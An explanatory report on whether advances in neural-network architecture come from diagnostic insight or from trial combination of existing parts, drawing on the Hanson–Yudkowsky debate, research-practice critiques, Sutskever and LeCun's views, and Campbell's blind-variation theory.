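# Insight or Trial and Error: How Advances in AI Architecture Come About

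## What the dispute is about, and the parts from which networks are built

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights, that an automatic training procedure finds from examples. Before training, designers choose the network's architecture, meaning the operations it contains and how they connect. Researchers have replaced one architecture with another many times since the 1940s, and people who agree that the newer designs are better still disagree about where the improvements come from.

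The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had an early version of this disagreement from 2008 to 2011, when they argued over whether a single AI project could suddenly surpass all the others. The answer depended partly on how much architectural ideas are worth. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, described an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, with calculus as his example. Hanson, in *Debating Yudkowsky* (Overcoming Bias, 2011), cited the usual lore among older AI researchers that new architectural concepts are almost always rearrangements of old ones. He added that most of the value in innovation comes from many small steps.

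Neither position was easy to check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the exchange, describes how painful it was to look for clear predictions in 700 pages. The comments on the review do not settle whether anyone can tell a deep insight from a clever hack before testing it.

In this report, an insight about architecture is a correct diagnosis of what limits an existing method, made before testing and specific enough to show which change should help. Trial combination means putting existing components together and keeping what scores better, without a prior explanation of why it should. A component is any reusable part of an architecture or its training recipe.

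The insight claim is that most of the architectural changes that mattered began with such a diagnosis. It is false if the inventors mostly had no diagnosis or had a wrong one. The combination claim is that most of those changes began with trial combination. It is false if the inventors could mostly say in advance what would work and were right about why. Both claims could be false, because a researcher with a firm but mistaken diagnosis can still produce a design that works, and that case fits neither definition. A third camp thinks that both sides overrate ideas, and that computing power, hardware and data determine which designs succeed.

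### A network that predicts the next word

A network can be trained to read the start of a sentence and predict the next word. After "The letters that my aunt kept in the shoebox", a good guess is "were", not "was". The verb must agree with "letters", even though seven words separate them and the nearest noun, "shoebox", is singular.

Each word enters the network as a list of numbers. The smallest working part, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curved function f. Its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ). Wang and Raj (2017), in *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, trace this unit to a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had to set the weights by hand, and to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, which could learn them. One perceptron can separate its inputs only along a straight boundary, so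 it can compute AND and OR, but not "one or the other and not both".

Networks get past that limit by stacking neurons in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and a network's depth is its number of layers. Adding depth can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* reports a proof by David Rolnick and Max Tegmark that a problem with 100 input variables, which takes 2¹⁰⁰ neurons in a single layer, takes only 2¹⁰ spread over two. In the word-predicting network, the last layer produces a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

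Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For this task the usual choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. If "were" got a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.5 it falls to 0.69. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

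w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this step over a very large number of sentences. Because a network can do well on its training text by memorizing it, researchers compare designs by the validation loss, the average loss on text kept out of training. Before training starts, they also choose settings called hyperparameters, such as η or the number of layers.

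The harder problem is getting "letters" to bear on a prediction seven words later, and several well-known components are different ways of doing it.

- **Convolution** applies one small set of weights at every position in turn. If each application covers a word and the two before it, one layer reaches two words back, and the network needs four layers to connect "shoebox" with "letters".
- **Recurrence** reads the words in order and carries a running summary, the state, from each word to the next. Distance is no obstacle in principle. In training, though, each step back multiplies the error signal by some factor, and if the factor is one half, less than one per cent of the signal is left after seven steps.
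- **Gating** multiplies one signal by another learned signal that controls how much of it passes. In a simple recurrent version, new state = g × old state + (1 − g) × new material, with g between 0 and 1. At g = 0.98, about 87 per cent of the old value remains after seven words. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with several such gates.
- **Attention** gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions and computes the weights from the content. The network scores every earlier word for its relevance to the current position, turns the scores s into weights with the formula aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), and averages accordingly. "Letters" is then one step away, at whatever distance it stands. The price is that comparing every position with every other makes the work grow with the square of the text's length. The transformer, the 2017 architecture from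 which most large language models descend, relies on attention and does without recurrence and convolution.

Two more components make deep networks easier to train. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + F(x), so the layer only has to learn the correction F. Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range, typically by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps them from growing or shrinking from layer to layer.

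Suppose someone adds a gate, a residual connection and normalization all at once, and the validation loss drops from 3.40 to 3.20. To find out what each addition contributed, the researcher runs an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component and measures the result. If the loss is 3.21 without the gate and 3.35 without the residual connection, the gate contributed almost nothing. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to doing research with AI assistants, makes it a rule to change exactly one thing per experiment. It warns that AI agents tend to combine their next idea with the change that has just worked.

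Human researchers do the same. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticize papers that propose many tweaks without proper ablations, which leads readers to assume that every tweak is necessary. They also say that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. The numbers above show that the residual connection matters, but not why.

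### Having an idea, keeping it and explaining it

Arguments about insight tend to conflate generating ideas, using experiments to choose which versions to keep, and explaining why the chosen versions work. The explanation can come early or late. Understanding can play a part in any of these stages and be missing from the others.

In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) describe a way of working they call "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent. Students start from an existing architecture and modify it by trial and error, with no sound hypothesis. When a change helps a little, they push further in that direction, and when they reach a publishable score, they make up an explanation. The psychologist Norbert Kerr had named this last step HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) in 1998. It means presenting an afterthought as if it had been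 the original hypothesis.

An improvement is no less real if researchers explain it only after seeing the results. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) damages theoretical inferences but not statistical ones. So a network may predict words better even if its inventors' paper is wrong about why.

Selection has its own weakness, because a useless change can look like an improvement by luck. Two training runs of the same network from different random starting points end with slightly different losses. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.01 and someone tries twenty changes that have no effect, the best of the twenty will on average look about 0.019 better than the original. Reusing one test set many times adds to the problem. Gencoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Benjamin Recht and others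 built a fresh test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images, and found that the accuracy of several established architectures fell by 4 to 15 per cent.

Most real designs probably combine insight with trial and error. A researcher might notice that the word predictor fails mainly when subject and verb stand far apart, conclude that its state loses early words, and add a gate to protect them. She used insight to generate the idea, but she may have no idea how wide to make the layers, so she tries forty settings and keeps the best. The reverse also happens, when someone adds a part on a whim and careful experiments later establish what it does. Ideas can also come from neither diagnosis nor trial. Lipton and Steinhardt mention the paper that introduced dropout, a technique of switching off random neurons during training, which speculated at length about sexual reproduction. They praise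 it for confining this to a section headed "Motivation".

A public dispute in December 2017 shows how easily the stages are confused. The researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in an award talk. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He wrote that attacking the field for this was like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot.

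This is hard to fault as a history of how inventions came to be explained, but it explains little about how people arrive at them. Watt's separate condenser came from insight in the strict sense, decades before the theory of thermodynamics. He had worked out that the existing engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder that it cooled on every stroke, and he added the condenser for that reason. Rahimi came close to this point in *Response to Yann LeCun*, where he said that he did not think the problem was one of theory and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems with which people could communicate their insights. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues later proposed that researchers delete parts of an algorithm one at a time and check whether it still works.

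Broad descriptions of the field need the same care. Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers usually start from a reproducible baseline and explore, so successes typically come from experiments and seldom confirm a prediction. This describes selection well, but a researcher exploring from a baseline may still have had an excellent reason for trying one change before another.

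### Four questions to ask of any advance

Four questions put the two claims in contact with the history of a particular design.

| Question | Answer if insight did the work | Answer if trial combination did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone state the limitation before the design existed? | Yes, precisely enough to single out the change | No, or so loosely that many changes would have fitted |
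| Did the components already exist? | Sometimes | Nearly always |
| How many alternatives did the inventors try? | Few, mostly close variants | Many, mostly failures |
| Did the stated reason survive later tests? | Usually | About as often as any plausible guess |

Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others. Familiar components prove little, since a person with a correct diagnosis may well use an existing part, but a new component does count against the combination claim. A stated limitation supports the insight claim only if it is specific. If everyone knew that recurrent networks lose early words and a hundred people tried a hundred cures, the one who succeeded cannot claim insight just for knowing about the problem. A long list of failures counts against the insight claim only if the failures were rival designs, rather than one design tried with forty values of η.

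Published papers are fairly good evidence on two of the questions. Anyone can use the dates of earlier papers to check whether a component already existed, and other people's experiments can test the stated reason. Papers are weak evidence of when the diagnosis was made and how many alternatives were tried, because researchers write them after the results are in and have a strong incentive to tidy up the account. Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023), who have many years of combined experience training networks, write in Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* that papers "gloss over the process that led to their final results" for the sake of a cleaner story. They add that experts readily admit that some of what they do may lack a good justification. A diagnosis in a paper's introduction may therefore have been made shortly before submission, after the results were known.

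Most papers don't report how many alternatives were tried. *Show Your Work* (2019) sampled fifty papers with modelling experiments from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 74 per cent gave the best hyperparameter settings, but 10 per cent gave the number of settings tried. *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* asked authors at two large machine-learning conferences about their searches, and between a third and a half replied. Almost half of those who tuned hyperparameters did it by hand, and the typical search took fewer than 50 training runs. These figures cover hyperparameter settings, so any discarded architectures would be additional.

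Those discarded designs rarely reach print. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes testing various ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising as a form of HARKing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the share of papers reporting a positive result has climbed towards ninety per cent, and sees machine learning as no exception. Reviewers add to the pressure because, as Lipton and Steinhardt point out, they prize technical novelty, and a new architecture looks more novel than patient tuning. In their example, which concerns word prediction, Gábor Melis and colleagues retuned a series of published models on equal terms and found that the gains credited to elaborate architectures had come from better hyperparameters. A plain LSTM, hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

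As a remedy, Gencoglu and colleagues propose that authors first submit their hypothesis and experimental plan, that reviewers judge those, and that the paper be published whatever the outcome. This would record when each diagnosis was made, though they concede that good reviewers may be too scarce for it to work everywhere. For existing architectures, the best substitutes for such a record are earlier papers, drafts and the inventors' recollections, though the recollections also come after the results.

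## The view that advances come from diagnosing what limits existing methods

Inventors seldom leave a dated record of what they knew beforehand, so people who credit insight can argue instead from the number of possible designs. There are far too many to try blindly, and most do not work. Researchers keep finding ones that do, so something must be guiding their search. The obvious candidate is an understanding of why the existing method fails.

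### The arithmetic of blind search

Suppose the designer of the word-predicting network faces thirty yes-or-no choices, such as whether to add a gate or a normalization step. These allow 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, designs. If each takes an hour to train, trying them all on one computer would take about 122,000 years. A researcher who correctly diagnoses that the network loses early words can set aside every choice that doesn't affect how information travels along the sentence. If five choices remain, training every combination would take 32 hours.

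Early AI researchers ran into the same problem in their own programs. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, recalls the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. They believed it could solve any problem they could state as a search, and did not realize that most interesting searches grow too large to finish. Programs that play chess and Go well avoid this by using a neural network to score the possible moves and exploring only the promising ones.

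The game-playing programs support the first steps of the argument but weaken the last one. Their networks learned from experience to score moves, and they guide the search well without any explicit account of why the other moves lose. A researcher's sense of what is worth trying could likewise be a habit formed over hundreds of past experiments, which would guide the research without being insight.

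The number of tries a random search needs depends on the share of designs that work, rather than on the size of the space. If a million of the billion designs beat the current one, a random search needs about a thousand tries on average, which a large research field can easily run.

A bigger problem for the argument is cumulative selection, which means keeping each change that helps and building on it. Suppose each component changes the loss by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the network:

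loss = L₀ − (d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + d₃₀x₃₀)

Here xᵢ is 1 if component i is present and 0 if it is absent, and dᵢ is the amount by which it lowers the loss (negative if the component does harm). The researcher can measure every dᵢ by testing each of the thirty components alone and running the plain network once for comparison. Keeping the helpful components then gives the best of a billion designs in 31 hours, without the researcher knowing why any component helps. Gradient descent does something similar for a network's weights, and finds good settings among far more than 2³⁰ possibilities.

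Selection of this kind can break down when components interact. Take some invented losses for the word predictor:

| | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 3.40 | 3.41 |
| 40 layers | 3.60 | 3.20 |

A researcher who starts with the plain ten-layer network and tests one change at a time rejects both changes, since each makes the loss worse on its own, and never reaches 3.20. Testing every pair would find the combination, but with thirty components it would take 435 runs. If an improvement needs five components at once, there are 142,506 sets to try, and if it needs ten, there are about 30 million. A diagnosis is most useful in these cases because it can show the researcher which components depend on each other.

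Luck can sometimes substitute for diagnosis. The residual connections make the result only 0.01 worse here, no more than two runs of the same network might differ by chance, so a careless researcher could easily keep them and then discover that depth helps. Trial combination gets stuck only where every route to the better design passes through clearly worse ones, and experiments would have to establish how often that happens in real networks. The calculation also assumes the list of thirty choices, but somebody had to think of the residual connection before anyone could test it.

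### Yudkowsky's case in 2008, and what happened next

Yudkowsky argued for understanding in a series of blog posts in late 2008. One post concerned Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built robots from many small modules that act by reflex, with no central plan. When such a robot's leg hits an obstacle, the leg lifts higher, but no part of the robot represents what the obstacle is. Yudkowsky objected that Brooks's principles were mostly negations: not centralized, not synchronized, not planned. He imagined a wagon-builder whose wooden wagons keep catching fire and who resolves to build them from "nonwood". If the builder has ten materials to choose from, ruling out wood still leaves nine. Similarly, if a design involves thirty yes-or-no choices, rejecting one answer to one of them still leaves 537 million designs.

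Yudkowsky's counterexample was Sebastian Thrun, who led the team that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars. Thrun had written a programming language with probabilities built in, so that a robot could combine readings from several unreliable sensors. He used it to program a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines and trained the robot in under two hours. He estimated that comparable robots usually took at least a hundred times as much code. In Yudkowsky's account, Thrun had a positive idea of what a robot needs, which was a common way to represent uncertainty.

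The point about negations is sound, and it is why a diagnosis must single out a change before it counts as insight. The robotics example is less clear-cut. Yudkowsky himself understood that the Roomba, a commercially successful robot vacuum cleaner, used Brooks's architecture. One reader passed on a report that the leading robot-soccer teams also used it because it worked well and was simple to program. Another pointed out that when a field is stuck on one bad idea, advice to drop it may be most of what the field needs.

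Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprint a second post, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", which attacks the hope of building AI without knowing how intelligence works. Yudkowsky listed five plans of this sort:

- buy a computer as fast as the brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet
- program in a huge number of common-sense facts
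- copy a scanned human brain
- evolve an AI by simulated natural selection

He granted that the last two would work eventually, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. So he thought builders could succeed without understanding, but that everything would be slow and they would have no right to expect success. He compared such builders to alchemists, who memorized what acids do but could not have explained why any recipe should yield gold.

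Hanson said that some systems are just a mass of details, which people have to master one by one. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time.

Later developments counted against Yudkowsky's low opinion of the first plan. In the conversation that opens the post, someone asks whether he uses neural networks, and he replies "emphatically not". Elsewhere that year he remarked that they had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. Within a few years, as LeCun told Manyika, speech recognition on phones had switched to neural networks, less than eighteen months after the first papers showing that they helped. Image recognition followed in 2013. Almost every frontier model of 2026 still contains a transformer, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning*.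 By 2023 Yudkowsky was describing modern AI as inscrutable matrices of numbers that engineers nudge until they inexplicably start working.

He wrote that hopes tend to be unjustified without insight, but people with no theory of intelligence went on to build the most capable AI systems in existence. His defenders fairly point out that he was attacking a bad argument, namely that anything resembling a brain in one respect must share its intelligence, and that he never denied that neural networks could do useful work. They are also right that the networks of 2008 were unimpressive and that almost nobody foresaw the timing, but none of this makes his forecast correct.

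The insight claim about architecture, however, requires much less than a theory of intelligence. An engineer can know exactly why a recurrent network loses information about early words without knowing what thinking is. Yudkowsky's record is therefore strong evidence against his own demanding version of the view, but only weak evidence against the claim that researchers improve networks by working out what is wrong with them. His other complaint, that builders who do not understand an AI cannot predict whether it will behave well, does not depend on the forecast either.

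### Simple ideas that took decades

Yudkowsky later returned to the subject with Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, an online supplement to the book, they describe three ideas that sound trivial but took the field decades to find.

One trick is to shrink the random weights from which training starts. If a neuron adds up 100 inputs of typical size 1, each multiplied by a random weight of typical size 1, the result has a typical size of √100, or 10. Ignoring the curved function f, the next layer turns this into 100, and after ten layers the numbers reach ten billion. Dividing all the starting weights by 10 keeps the numbers near 1. According to the supplement, this trick came six decades after McCulloch and Pitts proposed their neuron in 1943.

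Another idea concerns f itself. Early networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives sensible values between 0 and 1 and has useful links to probability theory. But it is nearly flat over most of its range, so many weights get only a tiny gradient and hardly change. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and works much better. The remaining idea is to take larger steps for a weight when its tiny gradients keep pointing in the same direction. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this, as far as they know, to a 2012 proposal by Geoffrey Hinton.

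They conclude that researchers often find a simple solution only after decades of failed attempts, and cannot be counted on to see it as soon as it becomes important. Their larger worry is that superintelligent AI would not leave time for decades of failures. The delays could mean that insight is scarce, or that nobody had run the right trial.

Neither explanation is very satisfying for the starting weights. The square-root calculation takes a few lines, and anyone who had tried dividing by 3, 10 and 30 would have quickly seen the difference. Some of the ideas also existed long before most people used them. Kunihiko Fukushima put rectified units into a vision network in 1969. In 1993, Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun published a method that enlarges a weight's step as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. Gradient descent has a similar history. By the supplement's own dates, someone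 applied it to multilayer networks in 1967, but it became popular only after a 1986 paper.

The ideas probably lacked a setting in which they made a clear difference. In a network with one or two layers, the numbers do not grow very far and the sigmoid loses little of the signal, so a fair trial of either fix might have shown a small gain or none. The fixes matter in deep networks, but few people trained those because they trained badly without the fixes. This resembles the table of invented losses, where each change looked useless until the other was in place. A good diagnosis could have solved this problem by showing that several obstacles were present at once. Faster computers could also have solved it, by reducing the time lost to failed attempts. Scarce insight would explain the delays, but the rival explanations fit them about equally well.

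### Sutskever and LeCun on what is missing now

Some well-known researchers are now risking a lot on their own diagnoses. Ilya Sutskever helped create the language model GPT-3 and AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025), he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies improved their models mainly by adding data and computing power. He thinks research is becoming decisive again because the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

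Sutskever notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have helped with driving, since our ancestors needed to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than a model needs. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, which a machine could have too. He allows that human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the method harder to copy.

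This identifies a limitation but doesn't specify what to change. Sutskever said he had opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances made them hard to discuss, so outsiders can't tell whether he has an insight in the strict sense. He also described earlier research as tinkering, in which people tried one thing after another until something interesting happened, and he expects a return to that.

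Sutskever does give a good reason why conviction matters once testing begins. A correct idea can fail because of a bug, and the researcher cannot tell from the result alone whether to keep debugging or give up. Suppose that ten ideas out of a hundred are good and that bugs make half of the good ones fail their first test. The researcher then has 95 failures, including five good ideas, and rechecking them all takes nearly as much work as the original tests. Someone who can tell which failures are worth rechecking avoids most of that work. But a researcher who is wrongly convinced of a bad idea will also keep debugging it, and Sutskever bases his conviction on beauty, simplicity and correct inspiration from the brain, which are harder to check than a diagnosis.

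His company has had ample resources to test its ideas. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In July, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported on its new supply of hardware. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), relayed rumours of a first model that August and noted that the company had published no research in two years.

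LeCun's diagnosis is much more specific. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, because the vocabulary is finite. Video is different: even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and no model can usefully spread probabilities over all of them. A network that tries to predict every detail of the next frame is attempting something impossible, since much of the detail does not follow from what came before. LeCun's remedy, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, has an encoder E that turns each input into a more abstract summary, and a predictor P that works on the summaries. For a stretch of video x and its continuation y, training reduces

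‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

so the network can leave out whatever it cannot predict, much as the gas laws leave out the positions of single molecules. The remedy brings a difficulty of its own. If E gives the same output for every input, the error is zero and the network has learned nothing, so the designers have to prevent this "collapse".

A summary of this kind could serve as a world model, which predicts the state that would follow from the present state and a proposed action. LeCun told Manyika that an AI needs a world model to plan in situations it has not encountered before, and that a pure language model lacks one. He also thinks having experts write training answers for every kind of question is far too expensive. He grants that some systems built on language models already search by producing many candidate answers and picking the best, but he calls this primitive.

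His own record is mixed. For years he had championed self-supervised learning, which trains a network to predict parts of its data from other parts, and he was right about its importance. But he worked on video for at least ten years because he believed it was the way forward, and he admits he was surprised by how well such simple prediction worked for text. Rodriguez adds that the main improvements in 2026 came from better data, reinforcement learning, tools and memory built around the transformer, which is a reason to doubt that a new architecture is the most urgent need.

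Sutskever and LeCun may both be right, since existing methods could both generalize poorly and predict useless detail. They differ over secrecy, though. LeCun thinks unpublished work is not research, because people who avoid outside criticism can fool themselves, and he is scornful of small teams that claim to be nearing human-level AI in secret. He has publicly bet that networks that predict video pixel by pixel will not understand the physical world well enough to plan in it.

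## The view that advances come from combining parts and testing them

If Sutskever or LeCun is right about what is missing, a single good diagnosis could redirect the whole field. Robin Hanson thinks ideas that powerful are rare. In 2011, after debating Yudkowsky in front of an audience at the trading firm Jane Street, he gave five reasons on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Three of them are about how technology improves:

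- Most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements. Innovations that are useful across a wide range of tasks are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them, and intelligence covers an extremely wide range.
- New architectures mostly rearrange old ones.
- Most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously".

Hanson was arguing against the idea that one team could find an insight powerful enough to let it take over the world within weeks. He could be right even if researchers found every small improvement by careful diagnosis, so his reasons do not directly support the claim that advances come from combining parts and testing them.

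### Small steps, old parts and cheap hardware

Small improvements add up. Fifty changes that each make training 2 per cent more efficient together make it about 2.7 times as efficient. Dividing the credit is harder when changes depend on each other. The invented word predictor described earlier reaches a loss of 3.20 with 40 layers and residual connections, against 3.40 with ten layers and no residual connections. Removing the residual connections from the better network raises the loss by 0.40, and removing the extra layers raises it by 0.21. These increases total about three times the whole gain of 0.20, so "most of the value" has no definite meaning here. Researchers have since measured the sizes of many real improvements, but we can't tell from a change's size whether someone found it by reasoning or by luck.

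Whether new architectures rearrange old parts depends on what counts as a part. If mathematical operations count, every architecture is a rearrangement. Attention, for example, consists of multiplications, additions and exponentials, all centuries old. The claim is easier to test with larger parts. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár describes the field's knowledge as a web of methods joined by analogies. Some papers add a method with few links to the rest, such as dropout, and others find a link that explains why an existing method works. Many more fill a gap in a pattern. If methods differ in three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible methods, and anyone who notices that one hasn't been tried has an idea for a paper. Huszár recalls Zoubin Ghahramani joking that he and Sam Roweis wrote several papers this way with almost no effort.

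Huszár thinks researchers spend most of their time filling such gaps, because it is the least risky way to publish. That supports Hanson if his claim was about the number of papers, but not if it was about their importance. Huszár's list of genuinely new methods is short, but it includes dropout and a form of normalization that spread across the field.

The hardware reason has held up best. The later review of the debate cites AlexNet, whose code ran on graphics processors, making it possible to train a far larger network than before in about a week. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. But if cheap hardware made the difference rather than rearranged components, this reason supports the third camp more than the combination claim. Commenters on the review disagreed about whether modern chips or a copy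 of the paper that introduced the transformer would have helped researchers in 2008 more.

### Cyc, and how the forecasts turned out

Hanson also relied on the experience of Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, a program that searched for new concepts and rules of thumb. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko's architecture, but Lenat concluded that a lack of knowledge, more than architecture, made AI systems learn slowly. In 1984 he started Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand. For example, they record that Bob is an engineer by linking an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers with a relation meaning "works as". A separate program then chains such facts into proofs.

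In 2008 Hanson called the size of Cyc's knowledge base "truly spectacular" and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky gave Cyc almost no chance. He suggested replacing every English name in it with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well after such a change. He thought the test would show that Cyc had no knowledge of the real world. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast and that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Language models have since overtaken Cyc at nearly everything without its 25 million hand-written axioms, though the company behind it still has customers.

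Lenat's diagnosis was better than his remedy, since language models also depend on a vast amount of human knowledge but absorb it by predicting text. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, lists more people for the data than for the architecture, which supports Hanson's view that content matters a great deal. Cyc is still an odd example for anyone who favours combining parts and testing them, because Lenat began with a firm diagnosis and spent decades on one design. His failure slightly weakens the claim that advances come from insight, since it shows that a plausible diagnosis can lead to a poor design, but it does not show that trial and error would have done better.

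The later review, written about fifteen years after the debate began, identified five predictions clear enough to score. It scored each by which side's readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Subject | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Almost no chance of success | A promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| First machine intelligence | Hand-coded AI | Simulations of scanned brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
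| Sharing learned knowledge between AI systems | Very difficult | Easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Sharing improved methods between AI systems | Rare | Common | Hanson |
| Main source of progress | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better. Some commenters thought Yudkowsky was right about learned knowledge, since companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Hanson had also expected early variety to give way to standard designs, much as steam-powered cars disappeared, and AI did converge on the transformer. This is good evidence that the field selects strongly among designs, but it doesn't show how anyone came up with the transformer.

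The reviewer could not score the prediction closest to that question, about whether progress would take a few insights or many. Yudkowsky had suggested about ten, and possibly one or two. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. One commenter replied that the key idea of the transformer was very simple and that most of GPT-4's advantage came from more computing power.

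### What Campbell meant by "blind"

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a much more general theory in 1960. He argued that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention: people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, test them, and keep the ones that do. His argument is almost purely logical. Someone who already knows that an idea will work is not discovering anything, so every discovery must go beyond what the discoverer knows. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, quotes Campbell's phrase "fumbling in the dark" and extends the argument to combinations of parts. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is a deadly gas, but together they make table salt. If nobody can predict what a combination will do from its parts, people have to make it and test it.

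Blind does not mean random. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he once equated the two himself, though Campbell never had. In Simonton's definition, a variation is blind to the extent that its creator lacks prior knowledge of how useful it will be. He measures this knowledge by a number v, which runs from 0 for ignorance to 1 for full expertise. If p is the probability that the idea comes to the person straight away, and u is how useful it proves to be, then the idea's creativity is

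c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

An idea therefore has to be original, useful and surprising. When James Watson was working out how DNA's bases fit together, he knew that one of four possible combinations had to work, so v was about 0.25 for each. A person who is right for the wrong reason has a v near 0, however confident she felt. Campbell's theory therefore counts a successful design with a mistaken diagnosis as blind variation, which covers a case that the insight and combination claims both leave out.

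Choosing which parts to combine can take knowledge. Suppose exactly one of the word predictor's thirty optional components would stop it from losing early words. Someone who picks a component at random has a one in thirty chance of finding it. A researcher who knows where the information gets lost can narrow the list to five, which improves her chance to one in five, but she will still usually pick the wrong one.

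Whether a researcher who tries out promising components is searching blindly depends on the definition of "blind", as Kronfeldner (2009) explains in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*. Biologists call mutations undirected because an organism's needs do not make a helpful mutation any more likely. The researcher's choice is directed, because the knowledge that makes a component seem promising also makes her more likely to try it. Campbell later preferred the word "unjustified", meaning only that people do not know in advance whether an idea is worthwhile. The researcher is still blind in that sense, but Kronfeldner objects that hardly anyone would deny this weaker claim. Kronfeldner's main example is August Kekulé, whose knowledge of chemistry helped him both to think of benzene as a ring and to judge the idea afterwards. She notes that even Eurisko needed considerable specialist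 knowledge to avoid producing nonsense.

One reply, in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, is that the guiding knowledge itself came from earlier trial and error. That may well be true, but the insight claim requires only that the researcher used her knowledge, wherever she got it. Campbell seems to have allowed for this use of knowledge. In a passage quoted in *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?*, he describes people as first applying what they already know, even if it is only partly true, and searching blindly beyond that. The success of testing doesn't prove that the trials were blind either, because, as *The trial-and-error method* points out, eliminating bad trials and keeping good ones brings improvement whether or not foreknowledge guides them.

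### Arthur's theory of technology

In his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that every technology combines earlier ones and can become a component of later ones. The stock of parts keeps growing, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950.

Arthur and Wolfgang Polak had tested this idea in 2006 with a program that wired simple logic circuits together at random. Whenever a combination met one of a list of needs, the program kept it as a new part. It eventually produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. More than 10¹⁷⁷⁰⁰⁰ different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs, so the program could never have found this one by trying them all. Instead, it built up to it through simpler circuits that were useful in their own right. This answers much of the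 objection that blind search has too many possibilities to try, provided that useful intermediate steps exist. In the experiment, Arthur and Polak supplied those steps by writing the list of needs.

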